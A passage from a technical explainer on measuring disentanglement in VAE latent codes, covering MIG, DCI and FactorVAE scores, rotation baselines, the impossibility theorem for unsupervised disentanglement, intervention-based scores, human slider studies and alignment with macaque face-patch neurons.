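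Vu and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the squared reconstruction error, with its own weight $\lambda$. They trained existing β-VAEs for another 50,000 steps with this penalty. At high $\beta$, this improved the reconstructions and kept MIG and SAP from collapsing. They note that preserving the information does not by itself align coordinates with factors.

### Three scores, three winners on 3D Shapes

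Galperin and Köthe compared their entropy-ordered flows with several VAEs on 3D Shapes. They used ten coordinates from each model and computed MIG and DCI disentanglement on 20,000 held-out images. AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, slowly raises the amount of information in the code.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnealedVAE | **0.35** | 0.20 | 0.68 |
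| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.25 | **0.83** |
| Flow, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Flow, penalty weight 1 | 0.15 | **0.52** | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| PCA | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

A different model comes first on each score. AnnealedVAE is first on MIG but sixth of seven on the other two. The flow with the larger penalty is first on DCI disentanglement and fifth on MIG.

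The flow's MIG is low because of how it encodes colour. Three of the six factors in 3D Shapes are hues, each with ten values evenly spaced around the colour circle. A single coordinate would have to cut the circle somewhere and put two neighbouring colours at opposite ends of its range. The flow instead spreads each hue over a pair of coordinates. The two are about equally informative, so there is almost no gap between them for MIG to measure. Such pairs don't lower DCI disentanglement or the FactorVAE score.

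The pairs don't explain everything in the table, such as why AnnealedVAE does so badly on DCI. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. β-VAE's top FactorVAE score has a standard deviation of 0.15 over three runs, so its lead over the flow's 0.80 is weak evidence that β-VAE does better on that metric.

### Which score suits which question?

*Measuring Disentanglement* recommends DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice because it handles curved relationships and measures its three properties separately. The later results on large codes cast doubt on that as a general rule. Choosing a score to suit the claim it has to support is safer.

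| Question | Suitable measure | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Does $z_7$ predict glasses? | Stump gain or binned mutual information for that pair | Correlated attributes; picking the best of many coordinates |
| Does $z_7$ also carry other attributes? | Its full row of gains, with conditional gains for correlated attributes | Properties without a label |
| Is glasses confined to one coordinate? | The gap between the best and second-best coordinates, as in MIG | Low gaps from correlated factors or an empty code |
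| Does the code contain glasses at all? | Held-out prediction from all coordinates, such as $R^2$ or InfoE | Says nothing about single coordinates |
| Do a model's coordinates mostly carry one factor each? | DCI disentanglement, reported with informativeness | Inflated scores for large codes |

MCC is suitable when the factors are independent, the code has one coordinate per factor, and the sample is large. CelebA fails the first two conditions.

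Alongside any score, a report should give the number of coordinates and labelled images, and a separate result for each attribute. An average of 0.3 could come from one excellent coordinate and several useless ones, or from coordinates that are all mediocre. *Measuring Disentanglement* also advises running each score several times on the same code, because many scores involve random samples or trained predictors.

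Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on a random code with the same number of coordinates, factors and samples. Shuffling the labels of the real code serves the same purpose and, unlike using a random code, preserves any correlations between the real code's coordinates.

A randomly rotated code is a useful second baseline because it contains the same information as the original, but its coordinates are arbitrary mixtures of the original ones. Galperin and Köthe used this baseline to find a flaw in a simple version of their stability measure. When they randomly rotated the codes of two trained flows, the simple version still counted 527 coordinates as shared between the models, while the version they adopted counted none. The rotated coordinates looked alike to the simple version because they all mostly followed the same few strong directions in the data.

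For the stump test, we can scale the coordinates to equal variance, then repeatedly rotate the code at random and rerun the whole search. Suppose the code has ten independent, normally distributed coordinates, half the faces wear glasses, and the sign of $z_7$ alone determines which faces do. The best coordinate of the original code then has a gain of 1 bit, while the best coordinate of a rotated code typically has a gain of about 0.12 bits. If glasses depend instead on the sign of the sum of all ten coordinates, the best original coordinate has a gain of only 0.03 bits, and a random rotation will usually do better.

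## Should unsupervised training be expected to line factors up with coordinates?

If a randomly rotated code can be used to rebuild images just as well as the original, there is no obvious reason to expect training to produce the version whose coordinates match the factors.

### A turn of 45 degrees

Take a code with two independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. Half the faces wear glasses, namely those with $z_1 > 0$, and half wear hats, those with $z_2 > 0$. Now turn the code by 45 degrees:

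$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, because the joint density of two such coordinates depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images. Both codes therefore have the same reconstruction error and match the prior equally well. They also have the same FactorVAE penalty, because the total correlation is zero in both.

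The scores are very different.

| Measure | Original code | Turned code |
|---|---|---|
| Best stump gain for glasses, one coordinate | 1 | 0.19 |
| Best AUROC for glasses, one coordinate | 1 | 0.83 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| FactorVAE score (chance is 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stump gain for glasses, best direction | 1 | 1 |

A stump on $u_1$ classifies glasses correctly for 75% of faces, and so does one on $u_2$ with the sign reversed. Even a 10-degree rotation lowers the best gain to 0.69.

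### The impossibility theorem

A different prior can rule out some rotations, but it can't rule out every curved transformation that mixes the factors. If the codes fill a square evenly, for example, rotating them by 45 degrees produces a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix them completely and leave their distribution unchanged.

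The proof constructs such a mixture:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result, using a rotation in which every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Convert back to percentiles, and then to the original scales.

Step 3 leaves independent standard normal coordinates, so undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution exactly. Suppose size and colour are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a picture has size 0.9 and colour 0.5. If step 3 rotates by 45 degrees, the picture's new coordinates are 0.82 and 0.18. A picture with size 0.5 and the same colour gets 0.5 and 0.5. Changing only the size therefore changes both new coordinates.

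Two programs could draw pictures with the same distribution from different factors. One starts from size and colour, and the other starts from the mixtures and converts them back before drawing. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them. If its coordinates match one program's factors, they are mixtures of the other program's factors.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data, but real images may still have some structure that a particular model happens to exploit. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state what structure they are relying on, since assuming that the factors are independent is not enough.

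### What happened in 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods in practice by training six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They used six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets, most of them synthetic. Every model had ten coordinates and the same network architecture.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, reports that, on average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed.

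These shares depend on which strengths the researchers tried, so the difference between 37% and 41% doesn't mean much. But the seed clearly matters enough that one trained model is weak evidence about its method. Anyone running a stump test on a new kind of VAE should train several copies and report the spread of results.

Because runs vary so much, it would help to pick out the good ones without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and total correlation all failed to do this reliably. The researchers also tried choosing a method and strength by their scores in one setting and applying them in another. The table shows how often that choice did at least as well as a random one, using a new seed.

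| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

There were 36 settings and ties counted as wins, so a blind choice would win about 51% of the time. Tuning a model on dSprites and then using the same settings on CelebA may therefore be little better than guessing. Even with the best settings, we still wouldn't know which seeds give good results.

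All of the original six metrics except modularity ranked the dSprites models similarly, though agreement was weaker on some other datasets. The study's first draft reported less agreement, partly because of errors in the code for MIG, modularity and SAP. The metrics could still disagree about individual models. Two models trained on 3D Shapes had traversals that looked about equally good, but one scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the other scored 0.33 and 0.94.

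In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the noisy codes less correlated but the encoder's means more correlated. A possible reason is that the noise hides small correlated variations in coordinates the model barely uses. The penalties act on the noisy codes, so a model can satisfy them while its means remain dependent. This matters for any test that uses the means, including the stump test.

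### Why a VAE prefers some axes

At least on synthetic data, VAE coordinates match factors too often for chance to explain it. The likely cause is that the encoder in most VAEs, for convenience, adds noise to each coordinate independently (its posterior has a diagonal covariance matrix). When the amount of noise differs between coordinates, rotating the code generally makes the noise correlated, so the argument that all rotations are equally good no longer applies.

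Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show the effect with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixels:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

Noise in $x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$ adds $(16 + 9 + 25)\,\sigma_x^2 = 50\sigma_x^2$ to the squared error of the picture. Noise in $y$ adds only $3\sigma_y^2$. Suppose the KL term fixes the total precision, so that $\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2 = 1$. The model does best by encoding $x$ more precisely than $y$, which gives an error of $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$.

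If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the errors per unit of noise in the two coordinates become 30.5 and 22.5. The coordinates now matter about equally, so giving one more precision than the other barely reduces the total error. The lowest possible error is 52.4, more than twice what it was before the rotation, although the two models would produce identical pictures without noise.

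The best rotation has an error of 23.2. At that rotation, the two coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes add up to zero. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the same holds for curved decoders, as long as each coordinate is either precise or unused. Near each image, the noise adds the least error when different coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions. Burgess and colleagues had suspected something similar, and the penalty in Galperin and Köthe's flows imposes this condition directly.

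Disentanglement scores drop when a model's noise can be correlated between coordinates. On dSprites, a β-VAE with separate noise for each coordinate scored 0.33 on a version of MIG. An otherwise similar model that allowed correlated noise scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those whose directions were closer to perpendicular also scored higher, which may explain some of the variation between seeds.

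In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar comparison. They replaced the separate noise in a β-VAE with a flexible distribution produced by a normalizing flow, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

| Dataset and score | Separate noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
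| 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The flexible model has the same prior and the same pressure towards independent coordinates, so independence can't be the main reason that β-VAE's coordinates match the factors. Galperin and Köthe's flow without a penalty is further evidence, since training also pushed its coordinates towards independence but its TAD was zero.

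### When the preferred axes are the wrong ones

VAE training tends to line coordinates up with perpendicular changes that affect the picture by different amounts, and human attributes don't always have these properties. In the simplest case, a linear decoder, a VAE finds the same axes as principal component analysis. If two perpendicular directions affect the picture equally, every rotation between them gives the same training loss, so training doesn't favour any particular pair of axes.

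Correlation between attributes makes this worse. Suppose two attributes change separate pixels by equal amounts and are positively correlated. The principal components are then their sum and their difference, however weak the correlation is, so a linear VAE would put its axes 45 degrees away from both attributes. If one attribute had four times the variance of the other and the correlation were 0.3, the axes would be only 11 degrees off.

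Even for a curved decoder, the pressure towards perpendicular directions applies only on average. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, writes the best noise covariance $\Sigma_x$ for an image $x$ as

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J - (x - d(z))^\top \mathbf{H}\big],$$

where $d$ is the decoder, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise, $J$ holds the picture change per unit of each coordinate, and $\mathbf{H}$ describes how those changes curve. The entries of $J^\top J$ off the diagonal measure how much the changes of two coordinates overlap. Separate noise makes $\Sigma_x$ diagonal, so the model fits best when the right-hand side is diagonal too. But overlaps of opposite sign can cancel in the average, or an overlap can cancel against the curvature term. The formula also covers only the parts of the latent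 space where the noisy codes of real images fall. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle so unreliably. A higher $\beta$ widens the noise, so the pressure covers more of the space.

Allen also proves that perpendicular directions are not enough to make the factors statistically independent. The size of each coordinate's effect must also not depend on the other coordinates. This condition can easily fail for faces, because a coordinate for hair colour changes many pixels on an uncovered head and far fewer under a hat.

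Simon and colleagues prove a stronger positive result. Under their assumptions, a model that fits the data recovers the true factors, apart from their order and scale, even if the factors are correlated. One assumption is that the factors can take every combination of values within their ranges. They illustrate this with a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe the ball's position by length and width, or by distance and angle from a corner. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions, but only length and width satisfy the assumption. A further technical condition rules out interactions that appear only when several factors change together.

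Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, although it is presented as a challenge to it. The theorem allows any generator, while the result covers only generators that meet certain conditions. In tests on 720 flows trained on artificial data that met those conditions, a penalty for non-perpendicular directions greatly improved recovery of the factors, often making it nearly perfect.

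CelebA doesn't meet these conditions. Some combinations of attributes are impossible, because bald people don't have bangs. Smiling and opening the mouth both change the pixels around the lips, and their effects are unlikely to be perpendicular. A VAE could use one coordinate for a blend of the two and another for whatever remains. Background colour is a much better candidate for a coordinate of its own, because most of the pixels it changes lie outside the face.

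### Do the same coordinates come back?

If training had no preferred axes, each new seed would produce a different set of coordinates. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, checked this without using labels to define the match. For each dataset and method, they took 50 trained models with ten coordinates each and compared every coordinate with every other. Their measure of similarity is

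$$\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are noisy values of two coordinates for the same image, and $U'$ and $V'$ are second noisy draws. The measure is 1 if both coordinates carry the same information, even if one is a stretched or curved version of the other. Coordinates that carried less than 0.01 bits were left out.

On dSprites, only a coordinate for scale clearly recurred across training runs of a β-VAE with $\beta = 4$. With $\beta = 16$, coordinates for scale and both positions recurred. On CelebA, a coordinate for background colour recurred very consistently, while the models split most of the other information differently in each run. This fits the account of perpendicular directions, but it doesn't help the stump test because CelebA has no label for background colour.

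A recurring coordinate can also mix factors. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, the β-VAEs repeatedly split the information into the same seven pieces, three of which combined the camera angle with features of the car. A score based on the labelled factors would rate those coordinates as entangled without measuring their consistency. Murphy and colleagues also compared whole codes in groups of five models, and the codes mostly contained the same information. The seed therefore seems to affect how a model divides information among its coordinates more than what information it encodes.

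Rotating a latent code can also make its traversals look more complicated. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) took a model of 3D Shapes with one coordinate for wall colour and another for floor colour. They rotated the axes and used an image-recognition network to measure how much the picture changed along them. The total change was lowest when the axes matched the two colours and rose as they rotated away.

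They built a label-free score from this idea, Traversal Perceptual Length, which adds up the change along every active coordinate. They tested it on 1,800 of Locatello and colleagues' dSprites models. Among models with more than four active coordinates, a sensible cutoff because dSprites has five factors, its rank correlation was 0.72 with DCI disentanglement and 0.66 with MIG. Across all the models, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.49, so the score may help select good models without labels, but it is less reliable without the cutoff.

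Selecting models by a label-free score also brought only a small gain. Zhu and colleagues trained 30 copies of their own model and kept the ten with the best label-free scores. Those ten had an average FactorVAE score of 84.2% on dSprites and 93.4% on 3D Shapes, compared with 83.5% and 92.0% for ten unselected copies. They also point out that neither unsupervised training nor a label-free score can identify which description of the data somebody wants. Colour, for example, can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

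### Is alignment the wrong thing to ask for?

For many uses, it doesn't matter whether a factor lies along a coordinate. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates can do equally well on the original and the rotated code. One could therefore require only that each factor have its own direction in the latent space, perpendicular to the directions of the other factors. VAE training, by contrast, favours perpendicular changes in the pixels.

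This requirement is weaker than alignment, but some codes still don't meet it. In the turned code from the start of this section, the directions for glasses and hats are perpendicular. If we remove the glasses direction, what remains predicts hats perfectly and glasses no better than chance. In a code with coordinates $z_1$ and $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt2$, weighted sums can still recover both attributes perfectly, but the two directions meet at 125 degrees. Removing the glasses direction leaves only the second coordinate, which predicts each attribute correctly 75% of the time, so the removal loses some information about hats and leaves some about glasses.

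MIG is 0 for the turned code, so it does not capture the code's useful property. The angle between directions is a better measure for someone who wants to edit or remove an attribute, but it depends on the scale of the coordinates. Multiplying $u_1$ by ten changes the angle between the glasses and hat directions from 90 to 169 degrees, while every stump gain stays the same. The coordinates should therefore have equal variance before anyone measures angles.

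There is also little evidence that alignment makes later learning easier. For each model, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not consistently have higher ratios. The clearest exception was 3D Shapes, where models with high MIG or DCI disentanglement did better with boosted trees, probably because a decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time and needs several splits to follow a diagonal boundary. Many of their models were poorly disentangled, so the study can't show what a reliably aligned code would achieve.

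Alignment does matter if the claim is about a single coordinate. Someone who says that $z_7$ tracks glasses, or who wants to inspect a model by changing one coordinate at a time, needs the factor to lie along that coordinate. Finding another direction in the latent space that tracks glasses well doesn't support the claim about $z_7$.

### Comparing the best coordinate with the best direction

A low stump gain could mean that the code lacks the attribute or only that the attribute lies at an angle to the coordinates. The following comparison separates the two:

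1. Drop the inactive coordinates and scale the others to equal variance.
2. On the training images, find the coordinate and threshold with the highest gain for the attribute.
3. On the same images, fit a logistic regression to all the coordinates. Its weighted sum gives one new number per image.
4. Find the best threshold for that number, exactly as for a coordinate.
5. Compute both gains on held-out images.

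StyleGAN's separability score uses only a direction, so it can't make this comparison. The next table gives the normalised gains for four of the invented codes, each with half the faces wearing glasses. In the last column, the rule can be any function of the whole code.

| Glasses depend on | Best coordinate | Best direction | Any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of $z_7$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sign of $z_1$, with the code turned by 45 degrees | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
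| The sign of the sum of ten coordinates | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |

In the middle two rows, the model has encoded glasses in a simple form but not along its axes. The last row requires another test with a more flexible predictor, such as boosted trees. If that predictor also fails, the code probably contains little information about the attribute.

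When attributes are correlated, the gain from a direction is harder to interpret than the gain from a single coordinate. A regression for Male can combine information about hair length, beards and make-up from several coordinates, so its gain may be high even if no direction represents gender itself. The gap between the best direction and the best coordinate would then reflect how many useful clues the code contains, as well as any rotation. Conditional gains measure how much of the gap remains once a correlated attribute is known. With thousands of latents and few labelled images, the regression can also fit noise, so it needs a penalty on large weights.

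Anyone who knows which latent direction tracks glasses can rotate the code so that this direction becomes the first coordinate, and have the decoder undo the rotation. The rotated model generates the same images and now passes the stump test for glasses. But the axis was chosen using labels, so the result is not evidence that unsupervised training would have found it.

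## What does a high score show about what a model has learned?

Suppose $z_7$ has a normalised gain of 0.60 for Eyeglasses on held-out photographs, and the gain passes the checks for chance and correlated labels. The value of $z_7$ then predicts fairly well whether the person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The stump test does not show that the model uses $z_7$ to draw glasses, because it never changes the coordinate, or that a person could understand what $z_7$ means, because it involves no human judge.

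A latent coordinate can predict an attribute without controlling it. A fuel gauge works the same way: the needle shows how much petrol is in the tank, but pushing it up doesn't add any. In the heart-scan study, one coordinate scored 0.98 for gender, but changing it made no visible difference to the decoded scans.

A coordinate can also control an attribute without predicting it. In the earlier example where a face wears glasses exactly when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign, a stump on $z_1$ has zero gain. But if a decoder generates faces by that rule, changing only the sign of $z_1$ always adds or removes the glasses.

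### Changing the coordinate and measuring the output

In a VAE, the decoder is the part that could use a coordinate. We can measure how much it uses $z_7$ for glasses as follows:

1. Encode a photograph.
2. Make two copies of the code, one with a low value of $z_7$ and one with a high value. Leave the other coordinates as they were.
3. Decode both copies.
4. Run a separately trained glasses classifier on the two pictures and record how far its answers differ.
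5. Average the difference over many photographs.

If $d$ is the decoder and $c$ is the classifier's estimated probability of glasses, the result is

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big|\,c\big(d(z_7 \leftarrow \text{high})\big) - c\big(d(z_7 \leftarrow \text{low})\big)\Big|.$$

A latent traversal makes the same kind of change, but a person judges the results by eye from a few rows of pictures. The absolute value matters for codes like the same-sign example, where raising $z_1$ adds glasses to half the faces and removes them from the other half, so the changes would otherwise average to zero.

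We can also use classifiers to measure how changing the coordinate affects other attributes, then compare these effects with the coordinate's information gains for the same attributes. Suppose a coordinate encodes age and predicts glasses only because the two are correlated. Raising it might make faces older without adding glasses, in which case the decoder uses something else to draw glasses. If glasses do appear, the model has linked them to age and the coordinate controls both. The same correlation could mislead the glasses classifier, so it should first pass a test on young people with glasses and old people without them.

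An effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the decoder may not use $z_7$, or another coordinate may carry the same information, as Yeats and colleagues suspected happened in their ordinary autoencoder. Changing both coordinates together would distinguish the two cases.

### Flipping every bit of a code

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, studied classifiers trained on CelebA to recognise one attribute each. They trained a VAE to compress the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer into a list of bits. They then flipped the bits, decoded the result back into hidden-layer activity, and passed it to the classifier's final layer.

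The table shows how often the classifier's answer changed. It also gives the classifier's accuracy with the original activity and with activity rebuilt from the unflipped code.

| Attribute | Answers that changed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.9% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Attractive | 97.1% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Big Lips | 92.1% | 85.2% | 80.3% |

Replacing a photograph's code with one from another random photograph would change a yes/no answer at most about half the time, so flipping has a much stronger effect than an arbitrary change. For Smiling and Attractive, the code also preserves nearly everything the final layer needs. These results are good evidence that the classifier's answer depends on information in the code.

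They show much less about any single bit, because all the bits change at once. Suppose a code has eleven independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The next table compares three rules that could connect the bits to the answer.

| The answer depends on | Changes when all bits flip | Changes when one relevant bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| One particular bit | 100% | 100% |
| The majority of the eleven bits | 100% | 25% |
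| Whether two particular bits agree | 0% | 100% |

A flip rate near 100% could therefore come from one decisive bit or from eleven bits that each matter a little. A rate of zero could come from two bits that each control the answer completely. Flipping the bits one at a time would distinguish these cases, although some rules would also require flipping pairs.

Gat and colleagues trained another network to turn the hidden-layer activity into pictures. For the Smiling classifier, flipping the code often changed the apparent gender of the face as well as the smile. To check whether this reflected the classifier's training data, they trained two more classifiers, one on data where smiling was correlated with being a woman and one where it was correlated with being a man. The pictures for smiling faces looked feminine with the first classifier and masculine with the second.

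This check makes it likely that the classifiers had picked up the correlation. But the picture network has to fill in details that the hidden layer has lost, so some of what appears in the pictures may come from that network's training. And since the smile and the gender changed together, we can't tell whether the same bits encode both.

### An intervention score for comparing VAEs

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) intervened on one coordinate at a time. They trained five kinds of VAE, each with ten coordinates, on dSprites and four tables of records about income, credit, bank customers and wine. They used three random seeds for each combination of VAE and dataset, which gave 75 models.

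Their main score, causal effect strength (CES), is the average change in the decoder's output as one coordinate varies:

$$\text{CES}(j) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{51}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{n}\big\lVert d(z_j \leftarrow v) - d(\mu)\big\rVert_1\right].$$

The values $v$ are 51 evenly spaced points within three standard deviations of the coordinate's mean, $d(\mu)$ is the output for the unchanged code, and $n$ is the number of output values. The standard deviation here is the larger of the spread of the encoder's means across the data and the typical size of its noise.

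Latent traversals often vary a coordinate from −3 to 3, regardless of its spread. If the coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, this tests values up to 30 standard deviations from the mean, most of which hardly ever occur in training. With a roughly linear decoder, this would overstate the coordinate's effect about tenfold compared with a range of three standard deviations either side of the mean. Traversals should therefore use each coordinate's own range.

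Roy and colleagues compared all ten pairs of architectures on five scores. After correcting for the 50 tests, they found 11 significant differences. Nine of these were in CES, which separated all but one of the pairs. MIG and modularity separated none. Roy and colleagues base their modularity score on how the coordinates respond when groups of inputs change, so their formula differs from Ridgeway and Mozer's.

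This doesn't make CES a better measure of what the coordinates represent. Across the 75 models, CES had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error, which therefore accounts for about 79% of its variance. A decoder that reconstructs its input poorly tends to respond weakly to its code. On the income records, β-VAE had twice the reconstruction error of an ordinary VAE, and its CES was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the ordinary VAE.

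Roy and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction is part of how a strong penalty weakens the coordinates, not just a nuisance. They report that adjusting for reconstruction error shrank the differences between architectures but did not change their order. That is a reasonable defence of CES as a measure of how strongly a decoder depends on its code. But MIG measures something else, and it barely distinguished the architectures on dSprites, where they all averaged between 0.05 and 0.10.

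CES also counts every change in the output equally, whether or not it relates to the attribute. Suppose one coordinate adds glasses by changing 200 of a picture's 4,096 pixels by 0.5 each, and another makes every pixel brighter by 0.1. The average change per pixel is 0.024 for the glasses coordinate and 0.1 for the brightness coordinate, so the brightness coordinate looks about four times as important. Supporting a claim about glasses requires a measure of the change in glasses, such as the classifier's answer.

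The researchers also tested whether their scores predicted how useful the codes were to a simple classifier. Higher CES went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.28). Specificity, a related score for how selective each coordinate's effects are, had a correlation of 0.46 with the classifier's AUROC. These correlations pool five datasets with different tasks, so they may partly reflect which datasets are easy.

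### Can people understand the coordinates?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether people can understand a code by having them adjust it. Each participant sees a target picture and a second picture generated from a different code. They try to make the second picture match the target by moving sliders, one for each coordinate, and the picture changes immediately as they do. They can skip a target after about 30 seconds of trying.

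The first tests used two datasets with known factors, dSprites and a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five coordinates: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors directly. A match required 90% agreement between the pictures.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched |
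|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% |

People did better with the models that scored higher, so the scores seem to capture something that matters to a person using the sliders. But three models per dataset are too few to establish how closely success follows either score. The VAE's MIG on dSprites was 0.09, not far above the autoencoder's 0.03, yet people matched more than three times as many targets with the VAE. A low MIG therefore doesn't mean that people will find the code unusable.

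A person can match a target without understanding the sliders by moving each one until the agreement stops improving, then going on to the next. Some participants did this with the hardest models, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Ross and colleagues therefore also asked ten students to think aloud while working with models of handwritten digits. None described the autoencoder's sliders as understandable. All ten found it easier to understand a model trained with labels to give the digit its own control.

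In the larger online study of handwritten digits, with 15 people per model, the success rate rose from 38% for the autoencoder to 62% for β-TCVAE and 73% for the model trained with digit labels. All three had five continuous coordinates, and the last also had the separate digit control. These figures exclude anyone who matched none of the seven targets, which makes the difficult models look better than they were. With ten continuous coordinates, only 42% of the autoencoder's participants matched at least one target, compared with 88% for the model trained with digit labels.

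Other participants did a second task, closer to a single-coordinate test. They saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using example pictures for each level. The task did not clearly separate the models. On dSprites, people guessed correctly 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the autoencoder, but on the curves they did better with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%).

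The autoencoder's example pictures for a given level often looked alike, so people could match them to the question and predict the coordinate without understanding what it did. Some of the true factors were hard to predict even though their meaning was simple. For example, a rotation near 0 degrees looks almost the same as one near 360, so people could barely tell "low" from "high".

Another approach is to look at which pixels a coordinate depends on. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) mapped each pixel's influence on each coordinate for 120 VAEs trained on handwritten digits and 120 trained on dSprites, with $\beta$ set to 1, 5 or 10. If stronger disentangling made the coordinates depend on more distinct sets of pixels, their maps should have become less similar as $\beta$ increased.

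As $\beta$ increased, the similarity fell only slightly on handwritten digits (rank correlation −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that an encoder can compute both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. Two coordinates can therefore encode different factors and still depend on the same pixels, so a map that highlights the region around the eyes wouldn't show whether $z_7$ encodes glasses, eye shape or the direction of gaze.

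### Latent coordinates and neurons in macaques

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) found that the coordinates of a latent code often match single neurons in macaque brains, which had no part in training. There would be no reason to expect this if the code's axes were arbitrary. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of two macaques, made while the animals looked at photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on 2,100 faces, nearly all of which the animals had seen.

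The alignment score works much like the lasso version of DCI completeness, with the neurons' firing rates in place of the factors. β-VAE scored higher than an ordinary VAE, an autoencoder, principal component analysis, several classifiers and a hand-built model of faces. It did about as well as random subsets of the neurons did when scored against the full set.

To test whether single neurons were special, the researchers replaced them with random weighted averages of all the neurons. The alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline. This test resembles the one with a randomly rotated code but is harsher, because the averages used only positive weights. Any two averages would have a correlation of about 0.64 even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. A rotation would have kept uncorrelated neurons uncorrelated, making the comparison fairer.

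Among 400 β-VAEs trained with different values of $\beta$ and different seeds, models that did better on a label-free disentanglement score also aligned better with the neurons, with a correlation of 0.96. The same relationship held among models with the same $\beta$, so it wasn't only an effect of the penalty's strength. Matching single coordinates was informative here because the neurons provided a set of axes that nobody had chosen to suit the model.

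The researchers also used the match to reconstruct 62 faces they had left out of the model's training. They paired each latent coordinate with one neuron, estimated the coordinate's value from that neuron's firing, and ran the β-VAE's decoder on the estimates. Twelve neurons were enough to produce recognisable faces. The best reconstructions from the ordinary VAE and the autoencoder used 27 and 30 neurons respectively.

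The match covers only part of what the neurons respond to. A single β-VAE coordinate explained more than half as much of the firing as all 50 coordinates of the hand-built model for only about 10% of the neurons. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, a related study of people, notes that the dimensions its VAE learned seem to leave out fine details such as the size and position of the eyes.

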